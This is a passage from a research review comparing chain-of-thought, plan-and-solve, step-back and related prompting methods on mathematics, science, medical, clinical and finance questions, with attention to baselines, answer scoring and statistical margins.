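|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot chain of thought, Kojima and colleagues | 17, mainly GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | Arithmetic, everyday knowledge, symbol puzzles, logic | Direct answer | GPT-3: 10.4% → 40.7% |
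| Few-shot chain of thought, Wei and colleagues | GPT-3, LaMDA, PaLM, UL2, Codex | Arithmetic, everyday knowledge, symbol puzzles | Answer-only few-shot | PaLM: 17.9% → 56.9% |
| Self-consistency, Wang and colleagues | GPT-3, LaMDA, PaLM, UL2 | Arithmetic, everyday knowledge, school science, symbol puzzles | Few-shot chain of thought, one greedy reply | PaLM: 56.5% → 74.4% |
| Plan-and-solve, Wang and colleagues | GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | Arithmetic, everyday knowledge, symbol puzzles | Zero-shot chain of thought | GPT-3: 56.4% → 59.3% |
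| Step-back, Zheng and colleagues | PaLM-2L, GPT-4, Llama2-70B | School physics and chemistry, arithmetic, factual questions | Question alone | PaLM-2L: 75.8% → 84.3% |

The gains in the last column don't rank the methods reliably, because they are measured from different starting points. Few-shot chain of thought has the largest gain, 39.0 points, and plan-and-solve the smallest, 2.9. But plan-and-solve had to improve on a model that was already writing out its reasoning, and its starting score of 56.4% is about what PaLM reached with worked examples. GSM8K and StrategyQA are the only question sets that all five papers used. None of the papers tested law or finance, and the only science questions were at school level.

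No study seems to have run all five methods on the same open-weight models with legal, financial and scientific questions. The closest studies each cover part of this comparison. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* includes zero-shot chain of thought, plan-and-solve and step-back, but only on planning tasks and with closed models. Preet and colleagues tested eight techniques on multiple-choice questions, but did not include step-back. Vaddi ran five prompting strategies on nine models, but only in law.

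Combining these partial results is risky because the same method name can refer to different procedures. In the original plan-and-solve, the model writes its plan and solution in one reply. In the planning study, the model receives one request for 4 to 10 bullet points, with no actions allowed, and then a second request to carry them out. This two-request version is closer in form to step-back prompting than to the original method.

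### Asking for a direct answer and forcing one

Two studies that use a direct answer as their baseline may still have different baselines. Ariel and colleagues distinguish a requested baseline from a forced one. In the requested baseline, they ask for only the answer, but many models reason in writing anyway. In the forced baseline, they begin the answer themselves and allow only 16 more tokens.

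One example is a competition question that asks what number to multiply 10 by in order to divide it by 2/3. The answer is 3/2. When asked for the final answer without any working, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters still explained that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, and it answered correctly in 84 tokens. When forced to answer immediately, it wrote "10 × 3/2", which is wrong. When asked to reason step by step, it answered correctly in 218 tokens. On this question, chain of thought therefore improved accuracy only in comparison with the forced answer.

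The 29 models came from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families and had up to 35 billion parameters. They answered GSM8K, the 398 questions of MATH-500 with numerical answers, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. Ariel and colleagues ran every condition with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates, which differed in phrasing and layout, to avoid depending on a single wording.

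A requested answer counted as long if it ran past 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers. On average across models, 43% of requested answers were long on both mathematics tests and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. The share varied widely between models, from 0% to 100% on GSM8K.

The length of an answer is only a rough sign of reasoning. A language model, Claude Opus 5, read 2,525 of the requested answers and marked those that contained at least one step toward the answer. It found such a step in at most 1% of the short answers, but in only 63% of the long ones on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers restated the question or added similar padding. Two human raters agreed with the model about as often as they agreed with each other.

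Models that reason without being asked have less to gain from a prompt that asks them to reason. Ariel and colleagues measured the gain from chain of thought against two different baselines and checked which model in each pair gained more. Changing the baseline reversed the order in 18% of pairs on BIG-Bench Hard, 20% on GSM8K and 21% on MATH-500. On MATH-500, 314 pairs had gains more than 5 points apart under both baselines, and 50 of those still changed order. Switching to another template reversed the order in only about 4 to 8% of pairs.

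The wording of the request also made a large difference. When the prompt did not mention working, the models answered at length on every GSM8K question, and changing the baseline reversed 49.8% of pairs, as many as if the order were random. When the prompt forbade working under any circumstances, they still answered at length a third of the time. Forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six wordings tested.

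In an older study, Zheng and colleagues used the question alone as their baseline, which leaves a model free to reason. PaLM-2L probably did so on GSM8K, since its 75.8% score there in 2023 is hard to explain otherwise. If so, the reported gain from step-back prompting understates its gain over a true direct answer. Only four of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues examined constrained the direct answer.

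### Converting one gain into the other

The two gains differed widely even for the commercial model Qwen4-Max, which was the most accurate on both mathematics tests. Ariel and colleagues ran it with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500, it scored 2.7 points higher with chain of thought than with requested answers, and 16.0 points higher than with forced answers. Its requested answers were long on 79% of the questions.

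A simple formula accounts for most of the difference. Let C be the model's accuracy with chain of thought, F its forced accuracy, and w the share of its requested answers that are long. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain of thought and short ones as accurate as forced answers. The requested accuracy R is then a weighted average:

R = wC + (1 − w)F

Subtracting this from C gives the gain over the requested baseline:

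C − R = (1 − w)(C − F)

For Qwen4-Max, w is 0.79 and C − F is 16.0, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points. The measured gain is 2.7 points, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 3.9, which includes the prediction.

The formula works less well for other models because it assumes that unrequested reasoning gives the full benefit of chain of thought, which is only roughly true. Across the 29 models on MATH-500, forced answers were right 17.7% of the time, long requested answers 38.0% and chain of thought 46.9%, so unrequested reasoning gave about 70% of the benefit. The correction still removed most of the disagreement on MATH-500. Ranking models by their forced-baseline gains put 84 of 406 pairs in a different order from ranking them by their requested-baseline gains, and multiplying each forced gain by 1 − w reduced that to 24. On GSM8K, the number fell from 83 to 48. On BIG-Bench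 Hard, the correction helped only when the scoring accepted correct answers in the wrong format.

The correction failed on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. Ariel and colleagues had held this test back until they had finished the other analyses. The corrected gains put 88 pairs of models in a different order, compared with 84 without the correction. Many HotpotQA answers are long names, so a reply can pass 16 tokens without any reasoning, and only 20% of the long answers contained a reasoning step. The median gain from chain of thought was also only 0.7 points, so small differences between the baselines were enough to reorder the models.

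Legal or financial questions might behave more like HotpotQA than GSM8K, particularly where the answer is a name, a clause or a short phrase. The study did not test this, since it covered only mathematics, logic, language and general knowledge. It also shows that whether larger models gain more depends partly on the baseline.

### Which baseline to use

The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. A bank that would otherwise ask a model for just a figure wants to know how much chain-of-thought prompting improves on that request, where the model may already reason unasked. A researcher who wants to know what written reasoning contributes needs a baseline without any, and the forced answer is closer to that.

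Forcing an answer by beginning the model's reply can change more than the amount of reasoning. When asked for the answer alone on MATH-500, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote almost no long answers and scored 36.2%. It scored 50.7% when the researchers began its reply, so the opening itself seems to have helped. Many commercial services also do not allow forcing, because they do not let users write the start of the reply.

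Using the wrong baseline can lead a team to give chain of thought to the wrong models. Ariel and colleagues imagined a team that can use chain of thought on only a third of its models and wants to choose those that gain most. If the team picks them by forced-baseline gains but will use requested answers, it gains 13.1 fewer points per chosen model on MATH-500 and 8.8 fewer on GSM8K than if it had picked them by requested-baseline gains. The opposite mistake lost only 2.4 to 3.0 points on the three main tests.

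### When examples seem to help or hurt

The choice of baseline can also turn a gain into a loss. When Ariel and colleagues put five answer-only examples before each GSM8K question, they measured a loss of 5.67 points against requested answers and a gain of 2.87 points against forced ones.

The examples had nearly stopped the models from reasoning unasked. A model that sees five bare answers tends to give one itself, and the share of long replies fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. With requested answers, the models lost more by not reasoning than they gained from the examples. With forced answers, there was no reasoning to lose, so only the small gain from the examples remained. The two measurements ordered 181 of 406 pairs of models differently.

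This problem probably affects the gains Wei and colleagues reported less than others, because their baseline was a prompt with answer-only examples, which works much like a forced answer. It also means that some of the harm from answer-only examples in the legal tests described earlier may have come from shorter replies rather than bad examples.

### How the program reads the answer

On BIG-Bench Hard, the same five examples appeared to add 21.72 points when only answers in the requested format counted. When Ariel and colleagues also accepted correct answers in other formats, the gain shrank to 1.42 points. The examples had mostly taught the models to put their answer in a box, as the prompt asked, which raised the share of replies in the requested format from 56% to 99%.

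Ariel and colleagues scored their main tests in two ways. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the required box, while content scoring also accepts one elsewhere in the reply. Human raters checked 215 replies that content scoring had marked right and strict scoring had marked wrong, and they agreed with content scoring on 98.1% of them.

The choice of rule mattered a great deal for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a mixture-of-experts model with 10 billion active parameters. Asked for a direct answer, it usually wrote just the answer, without a box, so the strict rule marked it wrong. With chain of thought it used the box, and its gain over the requested baseline looked enormous:

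| Test | Gain, strict scoring | Gain, content scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.4 | 56.8 |
| MATH-500 | 81.7 | 47.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 41.5 | 27.7 |
| HotpotQA | 42.8 | 2.9 |

On HotpotQA, chain of thought improves this model's factual answers by about 3 points, far less than the gain in strict scores.

The same problem affected the first zero-shot results, and not only in the earlier StrategyQA example, where one closing phrase turned a gain of 42 points into a small loss. On Coin Flip, Kojima and colleagues measured a gain of 78.6 points with a closing phrase suited to the type of question and 34.0 points with the plain phrase "The answer is". Direct answers scored 12.8% with the first phrase, although guessing heads or tails gives about 50%. Most likely, the program could not find a "yes" or "no" in many of the replies. On a set of questions about dates, the gain was 18.2 points with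 the suited phrase and 28.2 with the plain one.

Kojima and colleagues also used different rules to extract answers from zero-shot and few-shot replies. Their program took the first item in the right format from a zero-shot reply. From a few-shot reply, it took what followed "The answer is", or searched from the end of the reply if that phrase was missing. A reply that mentioned two numbers could therefore be marked right under one rule and wrong under the other.

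Zheng and colleagues avoided such rules by having PaLM-2L judge whether each answer matched the correct one. This handles long replies better, but the judge also makes mistakes, and they list scoring errors among the reasons answers were marked wrong on TimeQA. PaLM-2L was also one of the three models tested.

### Length limits and broken formats

Researchers usually limit how many tokens a model may write, and they count a reply as wrong if it reaches the limit before giving its answer. This penalises whichever method writes most. Ariel and colleagues allowed 3,072 tokens for prompted chain of thought and 30,720 for the built-in reasoning mode of eight models, seven of them from the Qwen family. On MATH-500, these models averaged 85.5% with the reasoning mode and 90.2% with prompted chain of thought.

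These results don't show that the reasoning mode was worse, because even the higher token limit cut off 12.8% of its replies, and up to 38.5% for a single model. The models with few cut-off replies did better with the reasoning mode than with the prompt. When the researchers cut the same replies at 3,072 tokens, the average fell to 51.7%.

Chain of thought can also spoil the format of an answer that other software has to read. Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, gave 13 models written descriptions of simulated houses and asked where things were. The last of six levels asked for a complete map of which object was in which container, written in JSON, which programs can read only if the syntax is exact. Mistral-7B produced valid JSON 70.4% of the time when asked directly, but only 7.3% of the time when asked to think step by step first.

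According to the paper's main text, 11 of 13 models produced less valid JSON when asked to reason, while its appendix gives the count as 10 of 11. Pan and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning used up the tokens that the JSON needed, but they did not test this. Reasoning helped some of the same models when the answer was short. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, gained 12 to 18 points on four of the six levels but lost 7.6 on the JSON task.

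A financial team that feeds a model's output into a spreadsheet could easily run into this problem. Asking for the reasoning in one request and the formatted answer in another, as Kojima and colleagues do in their two-run method, should avoid much of it. Pan and colleagues did not try that, so how much it would help is unknown.

### What a sound comparison needs

A fair test runs every method on the same models and the same questions, but a study can break this rule without anyone noticing. Suppose method A scores 80% on a strong model and 40% on a weak one, while method B scores 78% on the strong model and was never run on the weak one. A's average is 60% and B's is 78%, although A did better on the only model that ran both. Preet and colleagues call a comparison of such averages the raw comparison. Their main results use a matched comparison, which keeps only the combinations of model and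 question set on which all eight techniques ran.

A report should also explain how the researchers obtained direct answers and how often the replies were long. Counting long replies needs no answer key, and Ariel and colleagues found that 50 mathematics questions were enough to estimate a model's share of them almost exactly. A team that does not yet know how it will use its models can request direct answers in half of a small trial and force them in the other half. In Ariel and colleagues' simulations with 100 questions, this split limited the worst-case loss on GSM8K to 1.83 points, compared with 2.78 for the better of the two baselines used alone.

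Researchers should score all methods by the same lenient rule and count wrong, unreadable and cut-off replies separately. Otherwise a change in the layout or length of replies looks like a change in ability. If they try several wordings of a prompt, they should pick the best on one set of questions and report its score on another, which the plan-and-solve team did not do.

Repeated runs are useful even at temperature 0. Cheng and colleagues ran each experiment once with a fixed random seed, so they reported no averages or margins of error. A fixed seed should make the same run repeatable, but it doesn't show how much the result would change with other examples. Greedy decoding also doesn't always produce the same output. When Ariel and colleagues reran 50 long replies from Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on their own machines, only one came back identical and nine changed between right and wrong.

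The number of questions in a test limits how small a gain it can detect. When Cheng and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on the 1,319 questions of GSM8K, worked examples corrected 92 answers and made 91 correct ones wrong. That is a gain of 0.1 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 2 points either way by the formula used for the step-back physics result. Some worked-example prompts in the same study had advantages of 0.2 points, which is well within that margin.

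Specialist tests are often much smaller. If a prompt changes 14% of the answers, as it did there, a test of 200 questions has a margin of error of about 5 points. If it changes a third of them, as step-back prompting did on physics, the margin is about 8 points. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take more than 3,000 questions.

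## How do the methods compare on science, medicine and engineering questions?

On multiple-choice questions, prompts that get an ordinary model to reason all do about equally well. In the largest controlled test, which researchers at IBM published in July 2026, zero-shot chain of thought, plan-and-solve and three similar prompts each beat direct answering by about 4 to 5 percentage points. None of them helped models that reason by default. The gains from written reasoning vary widely by subject, from more than ten points in mathematics and physics to almost nothing in biology and medicine. Written reasoning lowers most models' scores on real clinical notes.

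### Eight prompts under one protocol

The IBM test, ReasonLab, changes the prompt but keeps the same questions, model settings and rule for reading answers. It has 4,348 questions in ten sets. MedQA (500 questions) comes from medical licensing exams, and CURE-Bench (779) is about choosing drug treatments. FailureSensorIQ (500) asks which sensors reveal which faults in industrial machines. PhysicsQA has 45 questions, and a multiple-choice version of the AIME has 30. The other five sets include the fairly easy OpenBookQA and the graduate-level SuperGPQA.

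Preet and colleagues ran all eight prompts on twelve models and reported the results in two groups. The first group has eight Llama, Mistral and Granite models, most of them open-weight, which ran without built-in reasoning. The second has four open-weight reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. The matched comparison described earlier covers 80 combinations of model and question set in the first group and 40 in the second, and the scores below are averages over these combinations.

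| Prompt | What it asks for | Eight models without built-in reasoning | Four reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The letter of the answer only | 48.3% | 70.8% |
| Self-generated examples | Three similar questions with solutions, then the answer | 53.0% (+4.69) | 70.5% (−0.37) |
| Plan-and-solve | A plan, then a step-by-step answer | 52.9% (+4.61) | 70.3% (−0.51) |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | Step-by-step thinking | 52.7% (+4.41) | 70.7% (−0.14) |
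| Expert chain of thought | The same, as a reliability engineer | 52.5% (+4.25) | 70.3% (−0.50) |
| Inductive chain of thought | Step-by-step inductive reasoning | 52.2% (+3.92) | 70.7% (−0.17) |
| Self-generated document | A background text, then an answer that uses it | 47.2% (−1.09) | 67.9% (−2.95) |
| Repeated prompt | The direct request, several times over | 47.1% (−1.15) | 70.5% (−0.39) |

In the first group, each of the five prompts that request reasoning beat the direct answer in 55 to 64 of the 80 combinations. Gains this consistent would arise by chance less than once in a million tests. The best and worst of the five differ by 0.77 points, too little to tell them apart. With the reasoning models, the same five prompts scored slightly below the direct answer, by margins that could easily be due to chance.

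Only the background document clearly hurt the reasoning models. In the first group, repeating the prompt lowered accuracy slightly. Preet and colleagues describe that loss as not significant, although their table gives a p-value of 0.017, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Because seven prompts are compared against the baseline, a stricter threshold of about 0.007 would be appropriate, and the p-value is above it.

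The direct prompt allowed up to 4,096 tokens, so some models may have reasoned before giving the answer letter. If so, the gain over a forced answer would be larger than 4 to 5 points, for the reasons Ariel and colleagues found in mathematics.

### Which prompt won where, and at what cost

For models without built-in reasoning, self-generated examples came first on four of the ten question sets and plan-and-solve on three. Plain chain of thought, its inductive variant and the background document came first on one set each, and the direct answer on none. For reasoning models, self-generated examples came first on three sets, the direct answer and the repeated prompt on two each, and three other prompts on one each, all by margins under 1.5 points. One prompt would come first on each set even if all eight were equally good, so these counts are a poor guide to choosing a prompt for a given subject.

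The background document came first on AIME in both groups, although it did worse than the direct answer overall. AIME has only 30 questions, so this result is only weak evidence. The averages also count each question set equally, so PhysicsQA and AIME together make up a fifth of every score in the table above, even though their 75 questions are less than 2% of the total.

ReasonLab's token counts are for built-in reasoning, which the researchers could switch on and off in some closed models while keeping the direct prompt. Switching it on raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 61.2% to 73.9%, but Claude Sonnet 4's only from 68.1% to 70.2%. With a limit of 8,192 reasoning tokens, the four model families tested used an average of 590 to 1,611 tokens per question. Cutting the limit to 1,024 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 2.1 points. With the lower limit, Claude Sonnet 4 used 406 tokens per question and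 scored exactly the same as without reasoning. For GPT-5.4, at least, switching reasoning on raised accuracy far more than any change of prompt did for the models in the table.

ReasonLab leaves out self-consistency, step-back prompting and worked examples written by people. Each model gave one reply per question at temperature 0, so there were no multiple answers to vote on. Of the five methods, only voting has a measured gain for reasoning models on science questions. It added 1 to 8 points on GPQA-Diamond in the tests by Komiyama and colleagues described earlier.

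### Four answers in one reply

The prompt with self-generated examples shows how much a score can depend on how the answer is extracted. All eight prompts asked for the answer in a small block of JSON, but this prompt asked for a block after each of its three practice questions as well as after the real one. A model that followed the instructions therefore wrote four blocks, and the scoring program read the last.

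When Preet and colleagues made the program read the first block instead, accuracy with this prompt fell from 52.96% to 22.50%. The highest-scoring prompt in the first group became by far the lowest, because the program was now marking a practice question. About 95% of the replies contained more than one block, and in 72% the first differed from the last. The same change moved the other prompts' scores by an average of 0.1 points, so testing those prompts alone would probably not have revealed the problem.

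The template may also have hurt this prompt's performance. It comes from a version written for industrial sensors and includes an instruction to choose examples "involving different failure modes, sensor but same asset". Preet and colleagues used that wording unchanged for all ten sets, including the medical ones.

### Calculation and recall

A single subject can contain both questions that need calculation and questions that need recall. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each from chemistry. One involves the oxygen that 49 grams of potassium chlorate releases when it breaks down. The model has to balance the equation, in which two units of the chlorate yield three molecules of oxygen, convert 49 grams to 0.4 moles, and calculate that this releases 0.6 moles of oxygen. The other asks which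 of several molecules has a particular symmetry. A model that knows each molecule's shape can eliminate the wrong options.

Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, measured what reasoning adds in each subject of MMLU, the exam collection used in several earlier tests. They ran 15 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi and GLM families in two modes. In "fast" mode, a model answered immediately. In "slow" mode, it gave a quick answer, reasoned about it in writing and then gave a final answer. The table shows the slow score minus the fast score, in percentage points, for three of the models and for the average of all 15.

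| Subject | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Phi 14B | Average of 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +27.6 | +22.5 | +25.9 | +19.0 |
| Physics | +12.1 | +15.0 | +19.5 | +11.5 |
| Chemistry | +10.6 | +10.6 | +12.2 | +8.6 |
| Biology and medicine | −0.6 | +4.0 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Engineering | −0.8 | −0.4 | +5.3 | −0.2 |

Every model gained in mathematics and physics, while results in biology and medicine ranged from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 5.9. Two separate tests showed the same pattern, with gains of 20.9 to 40.2 points on MathQA and changes of −8.5 to +14.3 points on MedQA. The slow mode differs slightly from zero-shot chain of thought because it starts with a quick answer, and a model may stick to an early guess that it would not otherwise have made.

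The engineering result is surprising because engineers calculate a great deal. It may reflect MMLU's choice of engineering questions more than the field itself. Results for individual models also ranged from −6.9 to +9.4. A team should therefore consider how much calculation its own questions need rather than rely on the subject's name.

Because of these differences, a test's average gain depends on its mix of questions. With the averages in the table, a test that was half mathematics and half biology and medicine would show a gain of about 10 points. If only a tenth of the questions were mathematics, the gain would be about 2 points.

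Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in reasoning models. They tested the same models with smaller and larger reasoning budgets on questions from ten science tests, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA and SciBench. The larger budgets improved answers more on questions involving mathematics than on the others.

### What the answer options give away

Multiple-choice scores can exaggerate how well a model calculates, because the model can rule out options or work backwards from them. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compares multiple-choice answers with computed answers on the same problems, counting a computed answer as right if it is within 20% of the correct value. After a correction for guessing, the computed answers scored 12 to 39 points lower, depending on the model and on whether the comparison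 included problems with faulty answer keys.

Those faulty keys affected 19 of the 67 problem templates. Removing them raised scores for computed answers by 6 to 18 points but multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6. A model that chooses among options can still pick the listed answer when that answer is wrong.

The study did not compare prompts, so it does not show whether chain of thought helps more or less when the answer options are removed. But its findings do limit what a laboratory that needs numerical answers can learn from ReasonLab, where even the AIME questions come with three to six options, unlike in the original competition.

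### When the model lacks the fact

On recall questions, step-back prompting depends on the model producing the right principles. Li and colleagues tested how much the source of the facts matters. They had DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, work through each question, then extracted the general facts from its reasoning and placed them before the question in a smaller model's prompt. The facts left out details of the question and did not reveal the answer.

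On GPQA, facts extracted from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning raised Qwen2.5-7B from 35.3% to 47.2% and Llama-3.1-8B from 28.1% to 43.6%. Facts extracted from the smaller models' own reasoning made little difference (34.2% and 29.1%). Training the smaller models to reason at length raised their scores less than DeepSeek-R1's facts did, to about 42% and 39%. The gains from DeepSeek-R1's facts probably overstate how much a reference book could help, because a list of exactly the facts a stronger model needed also hints at how to solve the problem.

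A model may fail to use a relevant fact it has already learned. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical reasoning alone, then extracted facts from its reasoning on MMLU-Pro. Giving those facts to the original model raised its score from 59.0% to 63.7%. But the two versions did about equally well on a separate quiz of the same facts, so longer reasoning had apparently helped the trained model recall relevant facts it had learned before.

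Besides GPQA, Oh and colleagues used other science tests to compare chain of thought with their version of step-back prompting, which has the model name a principle for each part of a question. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B without search.

| Question set | Zero-shot chain of thought | Splitting only | Splitting with principles (step-back) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro biology | 51.9% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
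| MMLU-Pro chemistry | 25.4% | 24.6% | 22.7% |
| MMLU college chemistry | 49.5% | 45.4% | 43.0% |
| SuperGPQA science, medium | 15.1% | 14.6% | 15.1% |
| SuperGPQA science, hard | 4.5% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| SuperGPQA engineering, hard | 6.5% | 10.1% | 6.0% |

Adding principles helped in biology and hurt in both chemistry sets, which fits the idea that principles help with recall more than with calculation. The biology lead over chain of thought is 4.6 points, or 33 questions out of 717. If the two prompts gave different results on a third of the questions, as happened with step-back prompting on physics, the margin of error would be just over 4 points, and the lead would barely exceed it. The chemistry losses are within their margins of error. The bottom two rows can't be used to compare the prompts, because SuperGPQA questions have almost ten options on average and guessing would score about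 10%.

With Mistral Small, step-back prompting scored 44.4% on GPQA-Diamond and chain of thought scored 42.4%, a difference of four questions. Scores for single subjects are even less informative. According to *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), the test has 93 questions in chemistry, 86 in physics and 19 in biology, so one biology question is worth more than 5 points.

### Medical exams

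*A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models* (Hebenstreit et al., 2024) is one of the earlier comparisons of several prompts on medical and science questions. Between February and April 2023, Hebenstreit et al. tried ten zero-shot prompts on six models, including GPT-4 and the open-weight Flan-T5-XXL, with 33 questions from each of six tests. To combine tests with different numbers of answer options, they measured agreement with the correct answers using Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, Flan-T5's 22% accuracy on the five-option MedQA is an alpha of 0.02.

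GPT-4 scored 0.71 with the question alone, 0.77 with an instruction to plan first and 0.80 with "Let's think step by step". Its best score, 0.83, came from a longer prompt that asked it to work the problem out step by step "to be sure we have the right answer". Across all six models, however, the question alone averaged 0.49, the planning prompt 0.50 and "Let's think step by step" 0.51. On the two medical and two science tests, "Let's think step by step" scored lower than the question alone on three and 0.01 higher on the fourth.

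Hebenstreit et al. concluded that reasoning prompts significantly improve performance, but most of the differences they reported are within the margins of error. The 2026 ReasonLab results support a narrower claim, that reasoning prompts help models without built-in reasoning by a few points and that it hardly matters which one is used.

Chain of thought did worse in a test of MedGemma-4B, Google's 4-billion-parameter medical model. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) gave the model 4,183 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams (the MedMCQA set).

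| Prompt for MedGemma-4B | Accuracy on MedMCQA |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 47.6% |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 41.9% |
| Answer-only few-shot, 3 examples | 35.7% |
| Few-shot chain of thought, 3 examples | 40.8% |

Chain of thought corrected 512 wrong answers but made 750 correct answers wrong. In one of those 750, a question about organophosphate poisoning, the model correctly identified the condition and the antidote, atropine, then kept reasoning and chose a drug that would make the patient worse. Adding worked examples did not help either, as few-shot chain of thought scored 1.1 points below the zero-shot version, a difference too small to show which is better even with this many questions.

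The scoring may account for part of the loss. Replies could not exceed 256 tokens, and the program took the first valid letter as the answer. In one printed example, the model went through the options in order, beginning with "A) Tuberculosis", and reached the limit while discussing B. The program recorded A, although the correct answer was D. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that only 2.1% of chain-of-thought replies were unreadable, but that figure excludes replies like this one. The program can't have misread most replies this way, since it recorded A for only 52% of them, compared with 46% of direct answers.

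Another result from the same study suggests a further problem with the scoring. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, the model's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 27.3%, close to chance. Yet in a separate test on 1,000 of the questions, it averaged 45.1% over four orderings. Reordering the options can't plausibly have both effects on the same model, so the shuffling figures need to be rechecked before anyone relies on them.

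That second test also suggests that voting across different option orders suits multiple-choice questions. The model answered each question four times with the options in different orders, and its most common choice was right 49.0% of the time, about 4 points above the average for one order. Ordinary self-consistency keeps the order fixed, so it can't cancel out a preference for a particular position.

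The MedGemma results do not hold for every medical benchmark. Le, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning and CoT Prompting for Contextual Medical QA with LLMs*, tested open models of several families and sizes on PubMedQA, where the model answers questions about the abstract of a medical paper. They found that chain of thought alone could improve the answers and further training on such questions raised accuracy significantly.

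### Clinical notes

Hospital work often requires a model to find and classify information in patient records, which involves little calculation. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answers with zero-shot chain of thought on 87 such tasks, using texts in nine languages from health records, case reports and online consultations. Chain of thought lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 39.9 to 36.8 and Qwen2.5-72B from 41.6 to 38.9. The largest of the 13 gains was 2.2 points, for the small Qwen3-4B-Instruct. MedGemma-4B lost 0.9 points, much less than it lost on the exam questions.

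These scores average several measures, so the losses reflect more than accuracy. The researchers used accuracy for classification and word overlap with a reference text for summaries and written answers. For extracting items such as diagnoses, they used a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly added items. A reply can lose points on word overlap just by using different words. When the researchers retested four models with four versions of each prompt, the results went in the same direction on all four models, so the loss did not depend on one wording.

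The loss also grew with the length of the reasoning. GPT-4o scored about 5% lower with chain of thought than with direct answers on the tenth of cases where its reasoning was shortest, and about 15% lower on the tenth where it was longest. Numbers, units and abbreviations for laboratory tests appeared more often in the reasoning that led to wrong answers. A clinical expert who reviewed some of the replies found that one recurring mistake was treating a patient's past illness as a current one.

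Part of the loss may come from replies that the scoring program couldn't use. For one analysis, Wu and colleagues kept only models that gave a valid answer in more than 90% of their chain-of-thought replies, which implies that some models fell short. They did not test worked examples or voting, so their results apply only to simply asking a model to reason step by step.

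## How do the methods compare on finance questions?

In a January 2026 test of four open-weight models on company reports, chain of thought scored 2 to 14 percentage points higher than answering directly. Having the models write short programs for a computer to run added another 5 to 9 points. On multiple-choice questions in the style of a professional finance exam, simply asking general instruction-tuned models to reason step by step raised their scores by 6 to 25 points, unless they were already using a built-in reasoning mode. Voting has helped less than in school mathematics, and there is little evidence on plan-and-solve or step-back prompting in finance.

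### Company reports and professional exams

FinQA is the best-known test of calculation from company reports. It contains 8,281 questions about tables and text in real reports, with 1,147 in the test set, according to *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (Khatuya, Naidu and colleagues, 2025). Finance experts answer 91% of the questions correctly, compared with 51% for people without a finance background. ConvFinQA puts similar questions into conversations, where a question may depend on earlier ones to make sense. TAT-QA also combines a table with text from a real report, according to *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models* (2026), and some of its answers are phrases instead of numbers.

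The exam questions come from practice material for the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification, which investment professionals earn by passing three exams. The questions cover economics, bonds, company accounts, ethics and other subjects, so some require a formula and others require only knowledge. The third exam, Level III, also includes essays.

### Where a calculation goes wrong

Khatuya and colleagues print a FinQA table of one company's revenue by segment, in billions of dollars:

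| Segment | 2000 | 2001 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract generation | 1.7 | 2.5 | 47% |
| Competitive supply | 2.4 | 2.7 | 13% |
| Large utilities | 2.1 | 2.4 | 14% |
| Growth distribution | 1.3 | 1.7 | 31% |
| Miscellaneous | 0.15 | 0.2 | 33% |

Suppose the question is how much total revenue grew, leaving out the miscellaneous segment. The four segments add up to 7.5 billion in 2000 and 9.3 billion in 2001, so growth is 1.8/7.5, or 24%. A model that uses the 2000 figure for large utilities in the 2001 total gets 9.0 billion and answers 20%. One that uses the wrong formula, averaging the four percentages in the last column, answers 26%. One that uses the right figures and formula but mistakenly adds up the 2001 column to 9.1 billion answers 21%.

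The model can also get the sign or unit of the answer wrong. Another FinQA question asks for the variation in lease obligations, which fell from $148 million in 2011 to $124 million in 2012. The model's program gave −24, while the answer key has 24.

Models still make errors of reading and logic even when a computer does the arithmetic. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) examined 198 TAT-QA answers marked wrong from a model that wrote programs. In 47% the program used wrong values, in 33% the logic was wrong, and in 15% both were. The other 5% were correct. Of 100 FinQA errors that Khatuya and colleagues reviewed, 9 came from missing facts and 84 from faulty logic. Their system first uses a separately trained model to pick out the relevant facts, which may explain the difference. Its accuracy fell from 81% on one-step questions to 52% on those with more than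 two steps.

### The early scores

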